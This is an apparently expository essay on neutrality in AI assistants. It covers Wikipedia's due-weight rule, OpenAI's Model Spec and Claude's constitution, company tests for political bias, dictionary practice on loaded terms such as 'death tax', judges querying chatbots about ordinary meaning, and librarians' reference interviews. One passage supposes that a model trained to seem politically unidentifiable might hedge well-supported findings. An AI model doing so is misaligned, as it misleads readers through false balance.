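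Overton pluralism requires every reasonable view to appear but leaves open how much space each one gets. An encyclopedia follows Overton pluralism and also sets those proportions by giving each view its due weight. Both approaches depend on somebody deciding which views are reasonable or significant enough to include.

People often ask assistants for a partisan view, when they need a debate speech or want to understand an opponent. Encyclopedias don't offer this steerable pluralism, since readers can't ask Wikipedia for a partisan version of an article. Libraries meet the need by stocking partisan books, which carry their authors' names. A partisan speech from an assistant has no such author, so it matters more that the user asked for it and knows it is partisan.

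### Whether models can apply the rule

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested how well models apply Wikipedia's rule about biased language. The models they tested, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, are all several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The material came from a collection of passages that Wikipedia editors had marked as biased between 2004 and 2019, each paired with an editor's neutral rewrite.

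In the detection task, a model had to label a single passage biased or neutral. Half the passages were biased, so guessing would score 50%. Across 18 combinations of model, instructions and examples, each tested on 300 passages, the average accuracy was 58%, and the best prompt reached about 64%. Adding Wikipedia's own policy to the prompt made no statistically significant difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, Mistral-Medium erred towards calling them neutral, and GPT-4's errors were balanced. Since the passages and prompts were the same, the models must already have had different standards for neutrality.

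The task is hard for people too, which is part of the problem. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people asked to find the one biased word in a passage succeeded 37% of the time.

In the rewriting task, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed. It also changed a lot that they had left alone, and it added more than it cut, whereas the editors mostly cut. An editor would have to check every unrequested addition. Paid online workers compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, and rated GPT-4's versions more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. This complicates a company's efforts to teach neutrality through ratings, because the workers may have been responding partly to better grammar and style.

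Newer models would presumably score much higher. But the experiments covered only tone, which a model can judge without looking anything up. An answer can be calm in tone and still give half its space to the claim that the Earth is flat. A grader has to know what the reliable sources contain to notice this.

Hoffmann and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, trained a model to answer neutrally. Four writers prepared 300 questions and answers with sources, covering 89 disputed topics in the United States, and annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5. On the drinking age, a short rant in favour of lowering it scored 0, an answer with a reason or two for each side scored 4, and a fuller one scored 4.33. The team then used a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts only a small set of weights. The trained model scored 99.08% for overall neutrality, compared with 97.06% for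 the strongest alternative method. The gap was much wider on the qualities that, according to linguists, separate the best answers from good ones. The model scored 85.21% for supporting detail, compared with 60.25%, and 91.43% for avoiding oversimplification, compared with 68.74%. It did about as well on 30 topics that were absent from its training.

So a company can teach a model the form of a balanced answer with few resources. These scores, however, measure compliance with a different rule from Wikipedia's. The team wanted to reduce polarisation by making people feel represented, and chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so a peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral conviction could appear on equal terms. They also left out every topic on which scientists agree, which removes the cases where false balance does the most harm. They acknowledge that they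 have not settled where the perspectives should come from or which definition of neutrality is right.

### The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for Claude in a constitution. Each company writes and amends its own document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) came close to Wikipedia's rule. It told the assistant to divide its attention among views according to how widely they are accepted and how much evidence supports them. These two measures can conflict: 55% of the lake's residents accept the dumping view, but only one source in 20 supports it. OpenAI would presumably favor the evidence on a factual question, but the wording doesn't specify this.

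OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should now go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. This applies only partly to objectivity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarizes the rule as taking a side when asked and otherwise approaching questions objectively. So someone who has complained about the factory for an hour should get the same account of the dead fish as anyone else,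 unless they ask for the case against the factory.

The mechanism behind this predates the rewrite. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Context alone can change the weakest rules, such as those on tone. Objectivity is one level up, and changing it takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that this is because a shift in factual stance should be visible to the person who receives it. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden system instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that promises of this kind survived the October rewrite unchanged, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious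 answers and so teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious gap for due weight, because the rule is only difficult when people disagree about which views count.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), written mainly for Claude, is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms, and not volunteer opinions on the most heated issues. It should be able to make the best case for a view in terms its holders would accept. Reticence about its own views is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so rather than offer false balance.

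The two documents differ mainly in how they support the rule. OpenAI specifies who may turn off the objectivity default, while Anthropic describes how a fair-minded professional would behave. In practice, both companies ask for an Overton-style answer by default and a steerable one on request.

One of Anthropic's training aims fits less well with due weight. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) lists character traits that the company has used in training, and one is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. When one party disputes a well-supported finding, stating the finding will sound partisan to some readers, so a model that had learned this trait too strongly might hedge the finding.

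### How the companies test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The company's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to engage without a good reason.

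Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was small on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. Even the example answers that OpenAI had written to illustrate its standard scored above zero.

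OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test gives a model the same request from two opposing sides, for instance by asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. The company used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both requests get answers of similar depth, effort and strength of evidence.

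| Model | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as tied. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system instructions and the others with them. It found that such instructions can appreciably affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to this difference. The models also differed in how often they acknowledged opposing arguments (46% of answers for Claude Opus 4.1 and 31% for Llama 4) and how often they refused to answer (from almost never for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4).

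Readers may suspect bias when a company grades its rivals with its own model, although here the grader scored two rivals slightly higher than Anthropic's models. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, whose grades for even-handedness matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The two models grade consistently, but they learned from much the same text and could make the same mistakes. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

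Both tests are a year old and the models in them have successors, so the methods matter more now than the rankings. Anthropic's method measures symmetry, or equal time for each side. That is the right standard when two users each ask for a persuasive essay, but not for requests like "what research backs up this claim?", which the test also includes, because one claim may have far more research behind it. A model that reported this accurately could lose marks for giving one side stronger evidence. OpenAI's rubric is closer to due weight because it penalises lopsided coverage only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, though the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI also left web search out of the test because finding and selecting sources involves separate systems, although an encyclopedia editor would regard the selection of sources as the main thing to check.

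In March 2026 OpenAI added a broader set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, with a few examples each. This helps spot a rule that a model ignores, but a few examples cannot show much about fairness across hundreds of topics.

Researchers outside the companies have asked users whether they see bias in the models. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt got many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Hall suggests that companies could measure such perceptions and adjust to them. This makes sense as a check on tone, but using it as a standard for content would be like polling the residents, most of whom would find an accurate account of the lake biased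 towards the factory.

### The US government as a buyer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these conditions into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model.

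Under the order, vendors can meet the neutrality condition through disclosure, for example by showing the agency their system instructions, specifications or evaluations. This part is sensible, because a visible slant does less harm than a hidden one. But the order contains no rule for weighing views. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so the government takes a position on a contested subject while telling vendors to take none. A defender could answer that any customer may specify what it wants to buy, and that the conditions do not apply to what companies sell to the public.

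They could still affect the public, because companies have reasons not to maintain separate models for the government. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, the companies also have a powerful customer to whom they want to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was drawing attention to Claude's neutrality just as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

### If neutrality is impossible

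*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, because people choose the training text, the raters and the wording of the rules, and users have their own ideas of where the middle is. It adds that neutrality is not always desirable. But it follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so one model can still be more neutral than another. The paper suggests eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, such as covering the range of reasonable views or being open about a slant. Others apply to a whole system, or to the market, where people could choose among assistants with different and known leanings.

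The lake bears out the first half of the argument, because no denominator is neutral between the denominators. It also shows what approximation requires. Suppose an assistant gives fertiliser 150 words and the other two explanations 75 each. One measure of its distance from a standard is the number of words an editor would have to move to meet it:

D = ½ · Σᵥ |words given to v − words due to v|

D is 75 words if the standard is the reliable sources, 50 if it is equal time, and 90 if it is public opinion. Each figure is objective once somebody has chosen the standard. "As neutral as possible" has no meaning until then, so a company that uses the phrase should tell its readers which standard it means.

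People who disagree about the lake can still agree on whether an assistant is consistent, though an assistant can be consistent without being neutral. If it demands peer-reviewed evidence for one party's claims but accepts newspaper columns for the other's, it is being unfair by any of the three standards. Swapping the parties and comparing the answers will often expose this, and Anthropic's paired requests work well for that purpose.

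### Arguing in public and deciding in private

A company could adopt Wikipedia's policy word for word and still lack most of what makes it work, because the written rule summarizes how editors conduct their arguments. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a study of the article on clean coal technology, in which 39 facts went through 142 rewrites in three years. They also cite an estimate that about 40% of Wikipedia edits go into coordination between editors, such as reaching consensus. An assistant's answer goes straight to one reader, without anyone of the opposite opinion seeing it first.

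The choice of sources shows the difference best. If Wikipedia's editors decide that the local newspaper is unreliable about the lake, anyone can read the discussion, see who took part and reopen it. If a company's product ranks the newspaper low, or the company's raters have learned to distrust the newspaper, the residents will probably never know anyone made a decision.

Companies have some answers to this. They publish their specifications, OpenAI is asking the public where it disagrees with the balance in its new specification, and Anthropic has released its test for others to run and criticise. These steps help people dispute the general rule, but do much less to help them dispute how it is applied to a particular newspaper and lake, which requires most of the judgement.

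Wikipedia also often falls short of its own ideal. Johnson and colleagues note that the language editions interpret and enforce the rule differently, and that some have few editors and few sources in their own language. An edition with only a handful of active editors may well scrutinise a disputed article less than a large company would. But the editions cover subjects largely independently, so if one community misjudges a source, another may treat it more fairly. When a company misjudges a source, it passes the mistake on to everyone who asks its assistant about the subject, in every language.

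## Describing how words are used without ruling on them

An answer can give every view its due weight and still take a side through its choice of words. The US government taxes the estates of wealthy people who die. Many opponents of this estate tax call it the "death tax", a name its supporters rarely use. An assistant that discusses the tax has to choose a name for it. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to use neutral terms. Whether a term is neutral depends on who uses it and how other people hear it, and lexicographers have methods for finding this out.

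### How editors make a dictionary entry

Most editors at Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, spend an hour or two a day reading books, newspapers, magazines and electronic publications. When they find a new word or a new use of an old one, they mark it along with enough of the passage to show what the writer meant. The marked passage, called a citation, goes into a database and onto a paper slip. Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary* mentions comic-strip captions as a good source of words that people say more often than they write. In Merriam-Webster's video of the same name, the editor Peter Sokolowski explains that no academy or committee decides which words get in, and that lobbying plays no part.

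Next, an editor sorts the citations by sense. Suppose the editor has 200 for "death tax". In 40, mostly from legal writing, the term means any tax that a death triggers, including taxes on what heirs receive. In the other 160, it means an estate tax, nearly always the federal one. These are separate senses, because a state that taxes heirs but not estates has a death tax in the first sense but not the second. The editor then writes a definition for each sense that fits its citations and excludes other things.

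Labels come last. "Nonstandard" means that educated writers generally avoid a form, "offensive" that a word is likely to insult people, and "disputed" that people disagree about whether a usage is correct. Other labels mark register, the level of formality a word suits. Each is a claim about speakers and listeners, which evidence can support or refute. If opponents of the tax wrote 150 of the 160 citations in the second sense, the finished entry might look like this:

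> **death tax** *noun* **1** any tax that a death triggers, including taxes on what heirs receive. **2** *chiefly US, often disapproving* an estate tax, especially the federal one. *Usage:* Sense 2 is most common among opponents of the tax. The legal term is "estate tax".

### The quarrel over Webster's Third

The entry describes how people use the term but, unlike a prescriptive dictionary, doesn't tell them whether to use it. The two approaches came into public conflict in September 1961, when Merriam published *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*, edited by Philip Gove. Gove dropped the label "colloquial", and the note on "ain't" reported that many cultivated Americans used it in speech, though many people disapproved. Critics thought the dictionary had given up its duty to uphold good English. Their anger helped produce a rival, the *American Heritage Dictionary* of 1969, whose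 editors asked a panel of about a hundred writers and scholars to vote on disputed usages.

A descriptive dictionary can meet the critics' reasonable concern that someone who looks up "ain't" before a job interview wants to know whether it will make a bad impression. It can report that most of a panel rejects a usage, and readers can decide how much they care about the panel's opinion. A description is inadequate only if it omits such disapproval. According to Quick and Dirty Tips' *How Do Words Get in the Dictionary?*, the Associated Press and the *Chicago Manual of Style* now endorse Webster's Third. Many people take an entry for approval, whatever its label says. Robert Burchfield, a later editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, received death threats for including racial and sexist slurs, according to the same article.

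### What description asks of an assistant

An assistant that followed the descriptive norm could answer a question about the death tax like this:

> "Death tax" usually means the US federal estate tax, which applies to what a wealthy person leaves at death. Opponents of the tax prefer that name, while supporters prefer "estate tax", which this answer uses because it is the term in the law. Tax writers also use "death tax" for any tax that a death triggers, including the ones some states charge heirs.

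The third sentence has no counterpart in the dictionary entry. A lexicographer can mention a contested term without ever using it, but an assistant has to go on and discuss the tax. It is possible to estimate how much each name gives away. Suppose opponents say "death tax" in 60 of every 100 references to the tax, supporters say it in five, and both say "estate tax" the rest of the time. A reader who starts out thinking that a writer is equally likely to be on either side should then conclude

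P(opponent | "death tax") = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

P(opponent | "estate tax") = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

"Estate tax" leans slightly towards supporters of the tax, but it reveals much less about the speaker's position than "death tax" does. It's a sensible default, and the assistant can briefly acknowledge the lean. In some disputes each side has a word the other never uses, and then the assistant has to pick one and say so, or describe the thing at greater length. Newspapers handle this with style guides, which openly prescribe usage but only for their own writers, and companies that make assistants need something similar.

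An assistant should be just as open about register. If a user asks for help with a letter and the assistant changes every "ain't" to "isn't" without mentioning it, the assistant has enforced a rule that the user may not want. It could instead point out that "ain't" may put off an employer, and leave the choice to the user.

### Why a model is not a lexicographer

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) give several reasons to doubt that a language model is a better guide to usage than a dictionary, even though it has learned from far more text than any dictionary's staff could read. The companies behind the most popular assistants keep their training text private, so outsiders can't check which regions, decades or social groups it represents. They also can't pull out the passages behind a claim about a word, as a dictionary editor can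 with citations.

Post-training then moves the model away from ordinary usage. Much of the text used at this stage is requests and model answers that developers produced for training, and some of it is poor. In a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, a model asked for rhymes for "flung" offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung". Annotators rated this answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness. Human ratings may also help explain why assistants overuse words such as "delve". As machine-written text spreads online, later models learn from it too.

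The most interesting objection would apply even to a model with perfect training text. People write about words as well as using them, in dictionaries, textbooks and language forums. A direct question draws on

p(answer | "What does 'landscaping' mean?")

whereas a lexicographer wants something closer to

p("landscaping" | a description of the work)

The probabilities a model gives to sentences and the probabilities it gives to answers about those sentences are different distributions, and they may not agree. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that a model could give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one and still answer inconsistently when asked whether the sentence was good English.

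### Judges and the meaning of "landscaping"

American courts have made this a practical matter. Many judges read laws and contracts according to the ordinary meaning of their words, and they usually look for it in dictionaries. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered the case of James Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a child was later hurt. Snell's insurance policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. The definitions before the court would have led to different results:

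| Source | What counts as landscaping | Does the trampoline count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Webster's | Altering a landscape's plant cover | No |
| Oxford | Improving the look of land by reshaping it, planting or adding ornaments | Perhaps, if it improved the look |
| Dictionary.com | Improving the look of land, for example by planting or reshaping it | Perhaps, if it improved the look |
| Wikipedia | Any activity that modifies the land's visible features | Yes |

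Judge Kevin Newsom was dissatisfied with all of these definitions of landscaping. A rule that landscaping must involve natural things would exclude walkways, and a rule that it must be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. On a lark, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which defined landscaping as altering land for "aesthetic or practical purposes" and answered that the trampoline could qualify. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but answered that whether the trampoline qualified was a matter of opinion. The court decided the case on other grounds, because Snell had told the insurer that the business did no playground work. Newsom described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

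Newsom mainly argues that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. They also take context into account and cost little. Judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary over another, but a judge who consults a model can publish both the question and the answer. Surveys of the public would be more direct, but Newsom considers them impractical for courts. Newsom proposes using models only to supplement dictionaries.

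The agreement between the two assistants is weaker evidence than it looks. Both definitions contain the phrase "the visible features of an area of land", which also appears in the Wikipedia definition that Snell's lawyers quoted. The models probably repeated the Wikipedia article or something copied from it, in which case all three definitions the judge consulted came from the same source.

Newsom tried again later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching the cashier, and the court had to decide whether the cashier had been "physically restrained". Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026), the variation in the answers unsettled Newsom at first, but Newsom came to see it as a virtue, because ordinary speakers vary too and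 the answers shared a common core.

The comparison with speakers fails because a model's answers vary partly from random word choice, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature T, a word with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). Waldon and colleagues report that the legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times and got a plain yes 68 times and a qualified answer 32 times. If that split came from a single choice between two words at T = 1, the share of plain yeses would rise to 82% at T = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at T = 0.1, without any change in how people use the word "landscaping".

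Lee and Egbert also objected, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the *Snell* opinion contains no data on usage. Even Engel and McAdams, who favour consulting models, concede in *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning* that their percentages measure how likely GPT is to answer yes.

### How much the wording matters

Waldon and colleagues tested a small open model, Ministral 8B, on Newsom's question about whether installing the trampoline was landscaping. Its answer was that the installation could be landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", its answer was that this was not typically landscaping. They ran each prompt once on this one model, so the test shows only that such reversals can happen.

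Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a much larger test, asking 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes. They worded each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the person was *not* covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under every wording. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question. GPT-4 was more consistent, giving the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered, would confuse people too.

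The team also had answers from more than 1,300 people. With the best prompt wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but 17% of people thought the sculptor was covered.

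All these models are old, and current ones are probably far more consistent. The lawyer who wrote the *Colorado Lawyer* article had asked various models about an obscure game, Wilderness Frisbee, for nearly three years and received a different, often invented account each time. In June 2026 the three leading models all got it right. But a model can pass that test by finding one article. A model could give the same answer under all nine wordings and still be wrong about what most people mean, so each new model's answers need to be compared with human answers.

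Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Waldon and colleagues would let judges use them as debating partners, to find overlooked arguments about a word. That seems right, since a judge can check an argument without knowing where it came from. For measuring usage, Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, prefers embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them in a corpus. Other researchers can repeat the calculation, which makes the result closer to a lexicographer's file than a model's answer is.

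### What usage cannot settle

Even a perfect account of ordinary usage might not tell a court what a law means. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023) reports five studies, with 4,365 participants, in which ordinary readers paid close attention to genre when they interpreted legal terms. Neibart (2026), in *Lawyer's Meaning is Lawful Meaning*, goes further and argues that a statute means what trained lawyers take it to mean, so ordinary meaning is legally irrelevant. Counting citations can't settle that dispute, so judges have to settle it among themselves.

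In UMass' *Brewster Freeman Lecture 2021* (2021), a Merriam-Webster lexicographer described a similar limit: dictionaries define words, not the things they name. Editors follow specialists on technical terms, so they base the entry for "angina pectoris" on the medical literature, regardless of what lay people think it is.

When the same assistant answers questions about how words are used and about the things they describe, it's easy to confuse the two. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an animal-cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked a model whether it harms a dog to spend more than an hour in a car when it's 98 degrees Fahrenheit outside. Deahl wanted to test a claim about common knowledge. A yes might reflect what most people believe or what heat does to dogs, and a court that needs to know what heat does to dogs should ask a vet.

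Usage also doesn't decide what an assistant should write. A slur may be common in some group, and a good dictionary entry will record both that and the offence it causes, but the entry can't determine whether an assistant should use the word in dialogue for a novelist. Someone who wants to know whether the estate tax breaks up family farms needs figures on farms, whichever name the assistant uses for the tax.

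## Finding out what the reader needs, and deciding what to withhold

Someone who asks about the "death tax" may be curious about the phrase, or may have just inherited a house and be worried about the bill. A dictionary gives both the same entry, but a reference librarian can find out which one is asking through what librarians call the reference interview. An assistant can hold that conversation too, and librarians have spent decades working out how to do it well.

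### How librarians negotiate a question

The classic account is librarian Robert Taylor's 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*. Taylor taped long interviews with librarians who served specialists such as engineers and chemists. The librarians had found that people seldom begin by asking for what they want. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but needed material for a company proposal on commercial aviation. Another asked whether a certain place existed, and the conversation led to a search for information on rat repellents.

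Taylor explains this with four levels of need. A need starts as a vague dissatisfaction that the person couldn't put into words (the visceral need). It becomes a rambling description in their head (the conscious need), then a clear statement of what they don't know (the formalized need), and finally that statement recast as something they think the library can supply (the compromised need). The librarian usually hears the compromised need first, and has to work back to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, before searching. The levels are plausible, but Taylor took them from earlier work, and the interviews did not test them.

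What the interviews did yield was a list of five things that librarians try to find out:

1. what the subject is, and where it stops;
2. why the person wants the information;
3. who the person is and what they already know;
4. how the question fits the way the library organizes its material;
5. what kind of answer the person will accept.

Taylor considers the second the most critical, because people can often explain why they need something even when they can't define it. The fifth can change the whole search. An engineer who asks about an unfamiliar field probably wants a short review, and having only 30 minutes rules out most kinds of answer.

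Taylor also distinguishes a command from a question. A command names an item, such as a book by a certain author, and ends when the person gets it. A question describes an area of doubt, and it may change as the person learns more. One of Taylor's students wanted to know how a particular amplifier worked in a Philco computer unit, ran out of sources, and asked instead how such amplifiers work in general. Most search systems of the time could handle only commands. One of the librarians said that putting a question in writing didn't solve the problem either, because a written question gives no feedback. An assistant receives its questions in writing but can reply to them, so it is better able than a 1960s catalogue to treat them as questions rather than commands.

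The reference division of the American Library Association, now the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), first published guidelines for these conversations in 1996. The 2023 revision, which a Chinese-language library blog reproduces item by item in *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024), has sections on inclusion, approachability, engagement, searching, evaluation and closure. A librarian who follows it lets the person state the need in full, then asks open questions to learn more and closed questions to narrow the choice. *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), RUSA's draft of the same revision, gives "How much information do you need?" as an example of an open question and "Do you need a book or an article?" as an example of a closed one. The librarian then restates the request and asks whether they have understood it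 correctly.

During the search, the librarian finds out what the person has already tried and explains the choice of sources and search terms. Together they check whether the results are accurate, unbiased, up to date and comfortable for the person to read. Before finishing, the librarian confirms that the answer met the need and invites the person to come back. If the library can't answer the question, the librarian says so and helps find someone who can.

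RUSA's tone is gentler than that of Taylor's librarians, one of whom recommended being "eternally suspicious" of what people ask for. In the 2022 draft, RUSA describes the library user as the expert in what they want to know, and tells librarians to stay with the stated need instead of steering the person towards something the librarian prefers. Research from the 1970s gives this view some support. It suggested that perhaps 20% to 25% of questions at academic libraries did not represent what the person needed. That is a lot of misunderstandings, but it also means that most people ask for roughly what they want, and a librarian who cross-examined all of them would waste a good deal of their time.

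### One vague question, twice

In Owens and Brooks's *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions*, a visitor to a university library's online chat asked for the name of a good book for research on "educating the youth about protesting". The person on duty said that the main search engine on the page might have some good articles, but doubted that there would be any recent books, and offered no further help.

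The question could mean at least three things: the visitor might want to teach young people about the history of protest, advise young people who plan to protest, or study how young people become activists. A good librarian would begin by asking to hear more about the topic. Suppose the visitor is a trainee teacher who is teaching a class of 13-year-olds next week. The librarian might then ask whether the lesson is about a particular period, and whether the source has to be a book. If the lesson is about the 1960s and other formats would do, the librarian could restate the request as one for a short reading on the civil rights movement that 13-year-olds can manage, with some background for the teacher. The librarian might find a museum's teaching pack and a chapter in a history book, and would then explain where these came from, ask whether they suit the class, and mention the education librarian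 in case the trainee needs more.

An assistant could hold the same conversation, but it has less reason to ask first. Let p be the chance that its best guess at the meaning is wrong, W the cost of a wrong answer, and Q the cost to the reader of answering a question. Asking first is worthwhile if

p · W > Q

Suppose p is 25% and answering a clarifying question takes the reader 20 seconds. A librarian who guesses wrong might waste ten minutes of searching, an expected loss of 150 seconds, so asking is much better. An assistant that guesses wrong wastes perhaps a minute of the reader's time, an expected loss of 15 seconds, so it may as well answer. It could answer the most likely reading of the protest question, state its assumption in a sentence, and end by asking about the age group.

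This reasoning fails when the reader would act on a wrong answer. If someone asks which tax form to file and the wrong one would waste an afternoon, the expected loss is an hour, so the assistant should ask about their circumstances first. The reasoning also fails when the reader can't tell that the assistant has misunderstood. The trainee teacher would notice a reading list meant for activists, but someone who asks for the dose of a medicine without saying it is for a child may not notice that the answer is for adults. If the assistant states its assumption, the reader at least has a chance to correct it.

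Training may discourage assistants from asking questions. Raters who compare single replies could easily prefer a reply that answers over one that only asks a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer two turns later. Owens and Brooks's results suggest that library users have similar preferences. They scored 710 chats from two American university libraries against criteria based on RUSA's guidelines, and compared the scores with the ratings users had left. They put 56% of the chats in the top band, whereas 86% of the users gave the top rating. Only about half the chats got full marks for listening. The researchers gave the lowest possible score to the reply to the protest question, which the visitor had rated four out of four.

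The comparison depends somewhat on how the researchers matched a four-point scale to a twelve-point one, and it includes only users who chose to leave a rating. The visitor may also have known exactly which search engine the reply meant. But the users who gave the worst ratings mostly complained that nobody had replied or that their question had gone unanswered, and they seemed to care little about abruptness. Owens and Brooks also found opposite cases. In one, a librarian asked good questions, explained the search tool and linked to a sample search, but the user rated the exchange two out of four, perhaps because they had wanted a list of sources. A company that trained its assistant only on such ratings would teach it to answer promptly and completely, but would teach it very little about finding out whether it had understood the user.

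### What librarians owe the people who ask

People will explain why they want something only if they expect decent treatment. The 2008 version of the American Library Association's code of ethics, included in its *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)*, commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". It also commits them to protecting the privacy of what people ask for and read, and to not letting their own convictions interfere with access to information. The code is deliberately broad and does not prescribe what to do in particular cases. Many librarians rarely think about it. *Ethical Issues in Reference* cites a survey in which only a third of respondents consciously applied the code at least once a month, and another in which 57% of library managers were at best somewhat familiar with it.

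A good interview makes confidentiality harder to maintain, because someone who explains why they want a book on bankruptcy reveals more than someone who just borrows it. A librarian may have forgotten the conversation by evening, but a company that runs an assistant usually has a record of it. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that technology companies could use such records for purposes other than answering the question. A library can avoid that by running an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. RUSA's 2022 draft would have libraries keep identifiable transcripts inside the organization. A sensible rule for assistants in general is to ask about a reader's purpose only when it would change the answer, and to delete the reader's reply once it is no longer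 needed.

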